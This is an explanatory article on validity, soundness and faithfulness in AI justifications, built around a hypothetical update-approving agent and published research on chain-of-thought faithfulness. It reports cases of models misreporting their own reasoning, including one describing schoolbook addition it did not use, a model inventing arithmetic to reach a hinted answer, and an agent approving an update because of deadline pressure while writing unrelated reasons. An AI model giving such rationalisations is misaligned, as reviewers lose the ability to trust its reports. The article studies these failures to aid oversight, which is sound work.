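# Validity, soundness and faithfulness of the justifications AI systems give

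## What do validity, soundness and faithfulness mean for an AI system's justification?

AI systems often give reasons in words when they answer questions, approve actions or refuse requests. These reasons form a stated justification, whether they come before or after the output they support. A justification is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It is faithful if the reasons it gives actually produced the output. The terms validity and soundness come from logic, and faithfulness comes from research on interpreting machine-learning models.

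An invented case shows how these apply. An AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) reviews updates to a company's software before they go live. One update touches the logging module, the part of the program that records events for engineers to read later. The agent writes:

> The update changes only the logging module. An update that changes only the logging module cannot alter user data. So this update cannot alter user data.

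### The argument on the page

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The agent's first two sentences are its premises and the third is its conclusion.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The agent's argument is valid because it has the form "this is an F; no F can do G; so this cannot do G", which never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever F and G stand for. Because its validity depends only on this form, a reader can check it without opening the code, and the premises and conclusion of a valid argument can all be false of the code.

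Premise truth means that every premise is true. The agent's first premise concerns a single update, and a complete list of the changed files would show whether it is true. The second is a general claim about the software and needs far more evidence. It is false if the logging module has permission to write to the database of user accounts, even if no logging update has ever touched that database.

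A premise's truth also differs from its groundedness, which is support from the text the system was given. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, count a step as grounded when it is true according to the query, meaning the question and any evidence supplied with it. If the developer's summary reads "logging changes only", the agent's first premise is grounded in that summary, but the premise is false if the developer forgot to list a file.

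A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is true. Confirming every fact in a justification does not show that it is sound, because the conclusion may not follow from those facts. A false premise does not show that the conclusion is false either. If an agent gives a false reason for calling an update harmless, the update may still be harmless for a reason the agent did not give.

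### Support that falls short of a guarantee

Few real justifications are this complete. An agent in daily use would more likely write "Logging change only, safe to deploy." That sentence leaves out the premise linking logging to user data. Because it recommends an action, it also needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable, which it doesn't give.

People often leave out premises, mostly because the hearer can supply them. But the missing premise is often the doubtful one, and the reader chooses what it is. If the reader supplies "no logging change can alter user data", the argument becomes valid as far as user data goes, but it rests on a premise that may well be false. The premise "logging changes rarely alter user data" is easier to believe, but it doesn't guarantee the conclusion. Any argument becomes valid if somebody adds the line "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion",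 but then any doubt about whether the conclusion follows becomes doubt about that line.

With "rarely" in place of "no", the argument becomes non-deductive, which means its premises are meant to make the conclusion more likely rather than guarantee it. Inductive arguments, which go from observed cases to unobserved ones, are the most familiar kind: "the last 400 logging updates altered no user data, so this one will not either." Abductive arguments go from some facts to whatever would best explain them: "the crashes began an hour after the release and stopped when we withdrew it, so the release caused them." In both examples, the conclusion can be false even if every premise is true.

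For arguments like these, strength of support, which comes in degrees, replaces validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing a good inductive argument as one whose conclusion holds in a large proportion of the possible worlds where its premises hold, whereas a valid argument's conclusion holds in all of them.

New information also affects the two kinds of argument differently. If an engineer discovers that this update gives the logging module write access to the accounts database, the inductive argument no longer supports its conclusion, even though 400 earlier updates did no harm. The agent's original deductive argument is still valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but the discovery shows that the second premise is false.

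According to the encyclopedia, the view that most everyday argument is not deductive has gained ground in recent decades, though some philosophers still hold that deduction is widespread outside specialist circles, or that validity should remain the main test of a correct argument. The practical position seems clearer for AI systems, because claims that an action is safe usually rest on tests, past behaviour and incomplete knowledge of the surroundings, and go beyond that evidence. The same is true of much of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

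### Reasons written before the answer and after it

Validity and soundness don't depend on who or what wrote the three sentences, but faithfulness does, so understanding it requires knowing roughly how a language model produces text. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To write, it computes probabilities for the possible next words or word fragments, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

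A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

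Every word a model has written feeds into the computation of the next, so a chain of thought can be a cause of the answer that follows it. A justification written after the answer can only report what caused it, and that report may be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

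However, a chain of thought can come before an answer without causing it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four tasks with two possible answers each. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) at the last point before the chain of thought began, and tried to predict the final answer from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored above 0.9 on most tasks. The exception was a logical deduction task, where they scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the steps also improved accuracy most on this task, so the text seems to matter more where the model needs it. How far this applies to much larger models on long problems is an open question.

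### What it means for a reason to have caused an output

A stated justification is faithful when it gives the reasons that actually caused the output and leaves out no decisive cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual starting point, describes a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Barez and colleagues put this in causal terms, requiring an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another.

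Here, a reason caused an output if the output would have tended to change had the reason been absent or different. Suppose the agent again reviews the same update, but with one more changed file, in the accounts module. If it approved the original update because only the logging module had changed, it should now usually withhold approval. If it approves just as often as before, something else led to the approval. A deliberate change of this kind to the prompt, the written reasoning or the activations is called an intervention.

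The words "tended to" are there because a model usually selects its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for this reason against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. If, for example, the agent approves 97 of 100 logging-only updates and 4 of 100 that also touch accounts, the reason made a difference. If it approves 95 of the second group instead, the reason made almost no difference. One approval of each kind would be very weak evidence for either conclusion.

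The second half of the definition, that no decisive cause is missing, needs a separate test. Barez and colleagues add a false line to the earlier triangle prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy this into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. The false line is a cue, a feature added to a prompt to test whether the model discloses its influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought, and as unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly, bypassing the chain of thought.

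Redundancy complicates the plain meaning of "caused". Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can reach one conclusion by several internal routes, and that when one route is blocked another may take over. Removing a reason that did contribute to the conclusion might then change nothing. The definition still holds, but a reviewer has to be willing to remove two reasons at once before concluding that either played no part.

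A justification can make claims about the world or about the system giving it. "This update cannot alter user data" is a claim about the world, and its truth does not depend on what went on inside the agent. "I approved this update because it changes only the logging module" is a claim about the system, and it is true only if that reason caused the approval. Readers given the first kind of claim easily infer the second, because people normally assume that someone who gives reasons is giving their own.

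Plausibility, which is how convincing a justification seems to a reader, encourages people to assume that a good justification is also faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that language models are good at producing explanations that look logical and coherent, but that these explanations don't necessarily match how the models reached their answers. If something else determined the output and the model composed a justification to fit, the justification is a rationalisation, even though it may be a very good argument.

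### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

A model performs so many arithmetic operations for every word it writes that no short text could report them all. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so every explanation would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. Barez and colleagues are much more pessimistic about chains of thought, but they agree that a faithful one need not describe every internal computation.

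Researchers disagree about which omissions matter. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because turning a distributed computation into linear prose always leaves something out. They had three small models answer the same questions repeatedly. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen tries, while the other two stayed below 50%. Drawing more answers hardly raised the chance that a model would mention cues given as metadata or black squares.

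Their distinction is fair, but it is of limited use to someone reviewing an approval, who normally has only one justification to read and is not much helped by a cause that would have appeared in another. If a cue was enough to flip the answer, it was a decisive cause, and leaving it out makes that justification unfaithful. The steps that did appear may still have partly influenced the answer, which is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

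*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether someone who has read a model's explanation can predict its answers to similar questions better than someone who has not. A reader of the agent's three sentences would expect it to balk at an update that touches accounts. The more often such predictions are correct, the better the sentences explain the agent. Monitorability is a related measure of how well a reader of the model's reasoning can predict or detect a given behaviour. A chain of thought can omit a good deal and still be monitorable if what it contains reveals the behaviour.

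### What a reviewer has to look at

A reviewer needs to ask three questions about the agent's justification, and each requires different evidence. The first is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For a deductive argument, the reviewer can answer this from the text alone after adding any missing premises. For other arguments, judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion usually also takes background knowledge, such as whether the 400 earlier updates resembled this one.

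To check whether the premises are true, the reviewer needs the text of the justification, the list of changed files, the logging module's permissions, and anything else in the running software that bears on the second premise.

Determining whether these reasons caused the output requires evidence from the system itself. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of model reasoning, treats a text's internal consistency and its causal influence on the answer as separate conditions, since a consistent text may not have influenced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that the evaluation should exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality, because such judgements measure plausibility. To get this evidence, the reviewer has to run the agent again on altered updates, edit its written reasoning, or intervene on its activations. Someone with the three sentences and the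 company's entire codebase, but no access to the agent, could establish that the argument is sound and still not know why the agent approved the update.

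## Can a justification have one of these properties without the others?

A justification can be valid, have true premises or be faithful without having either of the other two properties. Small changes to the update example produce all eight combinations of having or lacking each property, which is enough to prove that none of the three guarantees another.

### Eight versions of one approval

Suppose the agent approves the update to the logging module and writes:

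> Only updates that touch the database module can alter user data. This update does not touch it. So it cannot alter user data.

This argument is valid, but it stops being valid if the agent leaves out one word:

> Updates that touch the database module can alter user data. This update does not touch it. So it cannot alter user data.

Without "only", the first premise describes one route to user data but doesn't rule out others. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent, which means inferring "not B" from "if A, then B" and "not A".

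Whether the premises are true depends on the code. We assume for now that the database module is the only part of the software that can write to user accounts, so the first premise is true in both versions. The second premise is true if the update changes only logging files, but false if it also edits a database script that the developer forgot to list.

Faithfulness depends on what led the agent to approve. In the faithful versions, the agent accepted the premises and reached the conclusion from them by the reasoning it wrote down. In the unfaithful versions, a note in its prompt mentioned that the lead engineer wanted the release today, and because of that note the agent would have approved the update no matter what the update touched.

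| Version | Valid? | Premises true? | Faithful? | How it comes about | Must the conclusion be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Only" included; no database script edited; the stated reasons led to approval | Yes |
| Sound rationalisation | Yes | Yes | No | "Only" included; no database script edited; the note led to approval | Yes |
| Faithful report of a false premise | Yes | No | Yes | "Only" included; script edited; the stated reasons led to approval | No |
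| Valid rationalisation with a false premise | Yes | No | No | "Only" included; script edited; the note led to approval | No |
| Faithfully reported fallacy | No | Yes | Yes | "Only" missing; no database script edited; the stated reasons led to approval | No |
| Fallacious rationalisation | No | Yes | No | "Only" missing; no database script edited; the note led to approval | No |
| Faithfully reported fallacy with a false premise | No | No | Yes | "Only" missing; script edited; the stated reasons led to approval | No |
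| Rationalisation with both faults | No | No | No | "Only" missing; script edited; the note led to approval | No |

A faithful justification can include a false premise, because an agent's acceptance of a premise can cause its decision even when the premise is false. Here, the agent relied on the developer's summary and wrongly accepted that the update didn't touch the database module. A reviewer could test whether this led to the approval by changing the summary and leaving the update alone. If it did, the agent should withhold approval when the summary reads "logging changes and one database script".

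Real models also produce justifications near the bottom of the table. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and included invented arithmetic. An analysis of its internal computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would give 4.

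### A faithfully reported fallacy

A justification can faithfully report a fallacy, though people often hesitate over how premises could produce a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Whether a conclusion follows depends on what the statements mean, but the events in a system that lead it from one statement to another can easily produce a conclusion that doesn't follow.

A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will work out 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14. The child's written working accurately records a wrong method, so a teacher who reads it can predict that the child will answer 35 for 71 − 46.

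The same is true of the agent that leaves out "only" and actually reasons that way. It will approve any update that leaves the database module alone, including one to a module that has its own access to user accounts. Its justification is a bad argument, but a careful reader can use it to predict where the agent will go wrong. If further training taught the agent to write "only" without changing how it decides, its justification would be a better argument but a less accurate account of its reasoning.

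Not all published definitions allow a faithful report of fallacious reasoning. Barez and colleagues list procedural soundness, by which they mean following correct standards of reasoning, among the properties they want from a chain of thought. They write that faithfulness does not strictly require it, since the model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all the properties on their list jointly necessary. The first statement is better. If soundness were necessary, a model that reasoned badly could not give a faithful report, because a report that showed good reasoning would be inaccurate and one that showed the model's actual reasoning would be unsound.

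*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging the faithfulness of individual chains of thought, separates these properties differently. Under its instructions to the language model grader, a chain of thought with factual errors can be faithful, but logically weak steps can make a factually correct chain unfaithful. A model can rely on a false premise or commit a fallacy and report either mistake accurately, yet under these instructions the report of the fallacy is more likely to be graded unfaithful.

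Weak logic can still be evidence of unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm when it should be 13 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer, so something unwritten must have contributed to it. In the child's subtraction, by contrast, the mistake carries through to the result, as one would expect if the child had used the written method.

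### A sound rationalisation

The opposite case is hard for a different reason. The agent has written a valid argument with true premises and approved a harmless update, so it is not obvious what could be missing.

The text contains a complete argument for the conclusion but no explanation of why the agent approved the update. This is easy to overlook because people use the word "justification" for both. An argument can show that an update is harmless even if nobody ever acts on that argument, but an explanation of the approval has to be about the agent, and here it would have to mention the note.

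The sound rationalisation and the sound, faithful justification can match word for word and concern the same code, so the difference appears only when something changes. Suppose the next update edits a database script, the developer lists the script, and the prompt contains the same note about the lead engineer. An agent that relied on its stated reasons will now withhold approval, while the agent that relied on the note will approve again and write a different justification.

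*Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls a chain of thought sufficient if it contains the information that determines the answer. Sufficiency does not show that the model relied on the chain of thought. The agent's three sentences are sufficient in this sense, because a reader could work out from them that the update is harmless, but the agent may not have used them.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from synthetic tasks in which each prompt has one correct intermediate step and one correct answer. A model's chain can match the correct one perfectly whether the model reasoned step by step or composed the explanation afterwards. The study therefore adds a stricter definition that also considers altered intermediate steps that do not fit the prompt.

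An agent can give a sound rationalisation without an unlikely coincidence, even though it has to find a good argument for something it decided on other grounds. If an update really is harmless, there will usually be a sound argument that it is, and language models are good at writing arguments. The only coincidence needed is that the note pointed to the right decision, and notes like this one will often do so if most updates are harmless.

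### What follows from what

The three properties are independent, but a valid justification with true premises must have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* points out.

By the same rule, an argument with a false conclusion is not sound. Suppose engineers find that the update did alter some accounts. The agent's conclusion was false, so either it did not follow from the premises or at least one premise was false. The discovery alone does not show which. If the agent wrote "only", a reviewer can see that the argument is valid, so a premise must be false, but the reviewer does not know which of the two. If the agent left out "only", both premises may be true. For example, the logging module might have its own write access to the accounts, which contradicts neither premise.

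A true conclusion doesn't show that the argument for it is valid. The encyclopedia gives an argument that John Paul II is a pope because he lives at the Vatican and all popes live there. Every statement in it was true while he held the office, but the argument is invalid because its form also leads from "all basketballs are round" and "the Earth is round" to "the Earth is a basketball". A true conclusion also doesn't show that the premises are true. If the unlisted database script only counts accounts for a monthly report, the update is harmless even though the agent's second premise is false. And if the note led to the approval, the agent can have reached a true conclusion with an invalid argument, a false premise and stated reasons that had no influence on the approval.

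A faithful justification doesn't guarantee that its conclusion about the world is true, since an agent can accurately report a mistake or a lucky guess. Measurements so far are consistent with this. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between how unfaithful a model's reasoning is and whether its answers are correct.

Soundness can depend on faithfulness, however, when a premise is about the system itself. Suppose the agent adds the premise "I based this approval on the list of changed files and on nothing else." If the note also led to the approval, that premise is false and the argument is unsound. A justification that fully and explicitly states what caused the decision therefore can't be both sound and a rationalisation. A weaker premise, such as "the list of changed files was one of my reasons", could be true even if the agent left out a decisive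 cause.

### Moving a fault into the premises

Adding the line "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion" makes any argument valid, even if its original premises have nothing to do with its conclusion. The CAUL OER Collective's *Implicit premises*, a textbook chapter by Stephanie Gibbons and Justine Kingsbury, illustrates this with an argument from "fish can't ride bicycles" to "the moon is not made of green cheese". The conclusion follows once someone adds "if fish can't ride bicycles, then the moon is not made of green cheese".

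We can also make the agent's fallacious argument valid by adding a premise: "If updates that touch the database module can alter user data, and this update does not touch it, then this update cannot alter user data."

If the logging module has its own write access to user accounts, the two original premises are true and the conclusion is false. The added premise is then false, because its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Adding it makes the argument valid but leaves it unsound.

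If the logging module has no such access, both parts of the added "if... then" premise are true. In elementary logic, an "if... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the added premise is true and the repaired argument is sound. By the same reasoning, the argument about fish and the moon becomes sound. Yet nobody would accept it as evidence about the moon, and the reason has to do with how anyone could come to know the added premise.

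Hitchcock explains in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* that a person can't support the added premise by first establishing the conclusion, because that begs the question, or by denying the original premises, because they are also asserting them. They need something stronger, most obviously a generalisation. In the agent's case, that might be "only the database module can write to user accounts", which is the information the word "only" supplied in the valid version.

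Adding a premise can make an invalid justification valid, but the added premise may be false, or the justification may give no reason to believe it. A reviewer still has to find out the same thing about the software before relying on the conclusion.

### Unstated premises

Readers rarely add a premise as artificial as that one, but few real arguments are valid without an added premise. Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio phone-in programmes. Whether a justification counts as valid therefore depends partly on which premises its reader adds.

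Even whether the agent committed a fallacy depends on this. In *Denying the Antecedent*, Burke (1994) searched 81 books, 78 of them logic textbooks, and a number of articles for published arguments that commit this fallacy. He found nine that critics had accused of it and concluded that none of them did commit it. In his view, the opening "if" statement is usually a preface that shows what the arguer thinks the matter depends on. The argument then goes from "not A" to "not B" with an unstated premise, "if not A, then not B".

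On this reading, the agent's first sentence explains why the database module matters, and the actual argument is "this update does not touch it, and updates that don't touch it cannot alter user data, so this one cannot", which is valid. Burke's rule of fairness is that a critic should not prefer the reading with the fallacy unless the evidence favours it. Sentence order can be such evidence. If the agent had written "This update does not touch the database module. Updates that touch it can alter user data. So this one cannot", the position of "so" would mark the general statement as a premise, and Burke would agree that the agent had committed the fallacy.

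His reading is fair to the writer, but it adds a premise the writer didn't state. Godden and Zenker (2015) argue in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* that, on a leading interpretation of "if" statements, the two stated premises don't support the conclusion without additional ones. The table's "invalid" entries therefore apply to the agent's words as they stand.

With an AI agent, a reviewer can get further evidence about which reading is right by running it again. Suppose the reviewer adds to the prompt that the logging module can write to user accounts. An agent that relied on the unstated premise should now withhold approval, since the new information contradicts that premise. An agent that reasoned fallaciously has no reason to change its decision, because both of its stated premises are still true. The result would not be conclusive, because the added sentence might prompt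 the agent to reason differently than it did the first time.

When a reader adds an unstated premise to make a justification valid, this also affects its faithfulness. If the agent relied on that premise, its text left out something that mattered to the decision. The omission is harmless when every reader would add the same premise, and more serious when the premise is doubtful. If the agent did not rely on the premise, the completed argument is valid, but it is the reader's argument and no longer a faithful account of how the agent reached its decision.

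### Are validity and premise truth really separate?

*The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the theory of argument, rejects the policy of adding premises to every argument until it is valid. Under this policy, an invalid argument becomes a valid one with a doubtful premise. All arguments are then equally good as logic and can differ only in the truth or plausibility of their premises, so validity might seem not to be a separate property. The chapter rejects the policy partly because it would abolish fallacies, and partly because a clear reconstruction may misrepresent what the arguer meant.

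Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) gives another reason for rejecting it. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple valid argument but refuses to accept its conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from them. When Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for another premise to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. Adding premises never removes the need for a step from premises to conclusion, and validity is a property of that step. Even the agent's repaired argument is valid only because "if P, then C" and "P" together guarantee C.

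Hitchcock thinks that ordinary arguments generally have no missing premise. In his view, a conclusion can follow from its premises because of a generalisation that the arguer uses as a rule, provided the generalisation would also hold in cases that have not occurred. On this view, "this update changes only the logging module, so it cannot alter user data" needs no extra premise, but whether its conclusion follows depends on how the software works. A reader could not determine that from the text alone.

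A reviewer can treat "updates that change only the logging module cannot alter user data" as a premise or as the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion. The choice affects whether an error in that statement counts as a false premise or a faulty inference, but whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them remain separate questions. Either way, someone has to look up which modules can write to user accounts.

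## Where does the distinction come from, and why is it often blurred?

Philosophers distinguished good reasons from the reasons people actually act on long before language models existed. An official, for example, might make a decision out of a grudge and then cite the regulations to justify it. Builders of AI systems encountered the same difference in the 1980s, and researchers have since described it using several sets of terms. The word "faithfulness" now has at least two incompatible meanings in papers about the same kind of model.

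### Reasons for acting and reasons for believing

Suppose a manager dismisses an employee who has been stealing, but she does it because he once embarrassed her in a meeting. María Alvarez's *Reasons for Action* (2016), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations on which a person acts. Here the theft is a normative reason for the dismissal, and the embarrassment is the manager's motivating reason. If she tells a tribunal that she dismissed him for stealing, she gives a good reason for the dismissal but misreports why she did it.

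Alvarez adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action whether or not the person took them into account. If the manager would have let the matter pass after a better night's sleep, her bad night helps to explain the dismissal, even though she never weighed it. Faithfulness in AI has to cover causes like this too. If the order of the options in a prompt decides a model's answer, a justification that omits the order is unfaithful, even if nothing in the model resembles weighing it. Testers can use an intervention to find what changed the output without settling whether a language model acts for reasons at all.

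Epistemologists draw a parallel distinction. A person with good reasons for a belief has propositional justification for it, but has doxastic justification only if they hold the belief for those reasons. The epistemic basing relation links a belief to the reasons for which someone holds it. The main accounts in Keith Korcz's encyclopedia entry on the subject include causal accounts, on which the reasons must produce or sustain the belief, and doxastic accounts, on which it can be enough that the person takes them to be good reasons for it.

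Keith Lehrer's best-known case against the causal accounts concerns a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because he read it in tarot cards. This leads him to re-examine the evidence, and he finds a complicated argument that proves the client innocent. He recognises that it does, but the crime is so horrible that without the cards he could not bring himself to believe the conclusion. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Defenders of causal accounts deny it, because the argument still does not influence what the lawyer believes.

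The lawyer's argument is a sound rationalisation. Someone can agree with Lehrer about knowledge and still want to know about the cards, because the lawyer may rely on them again in the next case.

Reasons can also produce a belief in the wrong way. *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Turri, 2010) describes two jurors who hear the same strong evidence and conclude from it that the defendant is guilty. One sees how the evidence makes guilt likely, while the other thinks it does because of what she reads in her tea leaves. Both rely on good reasons, but only the first juror's belief is reasonable.

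Something similar could happen with the agent that reviews software updates. Suppose it writes that only updates touching the database module can alter user data, and that this update does not touch it, but it actually approves any update whose summary from the developer lacks the word "database". If a reviewer adds a database script to the summary, the agent will withhold approval, which looks like evidence that it relied on its stated reasons. Yet the premise that only the database module can alter user data played no part in the decision. To find that out, the reviewer would have to vary that premise separately, for instance by telling the agent that the logging module can alter user data too.

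### What people report about their own choices

The philosophers stipulate the real cause in their cases. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tried to establish it by experiment. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and gave their reasons. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

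Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often have no direct access to its causes, and instead infer what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, much as an onlooker would. On this view, a sincere explanation can still be a rationalisation.

The design of the stockings study resembles that of a cue test on a language model, with position as the cue. Position shifted the group's choices, but the experimenters could not show that it had decided any particular shopper's choice, because they could not have her choose again, unaffected by her first choice, with the stockings rearranged. A tester can avoid this weakness with a model by putting the same question to it a hundred times with the options in each order.

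### Programs that recited their rules

Expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s, applied rules that programmers had written from interviews with human specialists. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describe some early explanations from such systems as fairly direct restatements of the hand-coded rules. These explanations were easy to make faithful, because the program could print the rules it had used. Users complained about other things, such as the wrong level of detail and wording that made little sense to them.

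Knowing which rule a program used does not show whether the rule is a good one. William Swartout addressed this problem in 1983 with XPLAIN, using a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The older program could report that it had reduced the dose because the patient's calcium level was high, but it could not give the medical reason, because the programmers had relied on that knowledge to write the code without including it in the program. XPLAIN recorded the medical knowledge behind each part of the program, so it could justify a recommendation as well as list the steps that led to it.

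In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) separated a program's line of reasoning from its line of explanation. They observed that human experts often explain a conclusion by building a new argument for it and leaving out how they reached it. Their system, Rex, likewise took an expert system's conclusion and searched a separate body of knowledge for a convincing path to it, which could differ from the path the expert system had followed.

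This kind of reconstruction suits a user who wants to know whether the conclusion is well supported. An engineer looking for a faulty rule needs the original trace, because the reconstructed account may not mention that rule. Wick and Thompson made the separation deliberately, and a designer using Rex knew which kind of text it would produce. When a language model justifies an answer after giving it, nobody has chosen which kind of text it will produce, and the reader can't tell from the text whether it recounts the original reasoning or reconstructs it.

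Mueller and colleagues expected newer machine-learning systems to have more trouble than older systems in producing even simple explanations, because a neural network contains no written rules to print or sentences for a programmer to copy out. They also predicted continuing difficulty in matching natural language to the actual decision process.

### Explanation, justification and plausibility

Part of the confusion comes from the word "why", which can mean "how come?" or "what for?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, takes this distinction from Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designer wanted them to roll. Someone who asks the agent "why did you approve this?" may want the events that led to the approval or the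 considerations in its favour, and a fluent answer to one can easily pass for an answer to the other.

Miller adopts a definition from Biran and Cotton (2017) in which a justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but is not necessarily meant to describe how the system made it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) attributes a similar distinction to Biran and McKeown (2014), in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" On this usage, the agent's three sentences about the logging module are a justification regardless of what caused the approval, and they are also an explanation if they are faithful.

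Explanation and justification are hard to keep apart in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite conversation research in which people who explain an event both offer causes and argue that these causes are real and relevant. They also note that research on explainable AI rarely defines justification formally.

Mueller and colleagues warn against equating explanation with justification, and against confusing descriptions of things in the world with accounts of how an AI system classified them. If a system labels a photograph "woodpecker" and adds "this bird has a red crest", the sentence describes the bird. It helps to explain the label only if the crest affected the classification. Yet elsewhere their review uses "justifications" to mean explanations of single decisions, as opposed to explanations of how the system works in general. A reader who applied Biran and Cotton's definition to that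 passage would misread it.

The confusion does the most harm when the decision is objectionable. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how an explanation can attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode or "leadership", that serves as a proxy for a legally protected one. A rejected applicant who is told that the problem was leadership may see no grounds to contest the decision.

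Researchers in language processing often conflated plausibility and faithfulness before Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished them in 2020. They discuss software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A judge who reads a plausible explanation may take it for the software's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it carries legal consequences.

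Miller suggests that a more convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one when the purpose is to win trust or get someone to act well. He acknowledges that the explainer and the recipient have different goals in such cases. A reviewer deciding whether to let an agent change live software is a recipient and needs to know when to withhold trust, so for this purpose a convincing but unfaithful account is worse than an awkward but accurate one.

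### One word with two meanings

Research on chains of thought took the word "faithful" from two fields. In summarisation and other text generation, an output is faithful if it keeps to its input. The word's causal meaning comes from interpretability research. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call these input faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and write that many researchers confuse them.

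Some studies in their survey fit neither meaning. Xu and colleagues have people label an output "faithful" if the answer and the reasoning are both right, "unfaithful" if only the answer is right, and "false" if the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues count an output as faithful if the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong. They would therefore call a bad argument for a wrong answer "faithful", while Xu and colleagues would call it "false". Neither study intervenes to find out what caused the answer, and a sound rationalisation counts as faithful in both.

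Lee and Hockenmaier try to organize this vocabulary into four criteria for a reasoning step: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is grounded if it is true according to the query. It is valid if it contains no errors, but they note that papers define this differently. In some, the step has to follow from earlier steps, in others it only has to avoid contradicting them, and in mathematics it usually has to be correct.

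These versions differ from validity in logic. Their example is the step "Albert Einstein died in 1965", although he died in 1955. The step is ungrounded if the query gives the right year. It is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those premises imply 1955. But if an earlier step had wrongly given his birth year as 1889, then 1965 would follow, and a logician would call the inference valid and the premise false. A grader who marks steps for correctness would count 1965 as an error with either birth year.

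A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where 42 came from. Deleting a step from a correct proof may make the next step incoherent, but that step remains valid because it still follows from what came before the gap. A step has utility if it helps to reach the correct answer. Some researchers measure utility by how likely a model is to reach that answer when it continues from the step. This resembles a test of causal influence, but it measures progress towards the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model gave. A step that accurately reports the mistake behind a wrong answer is faithful but has low utility.

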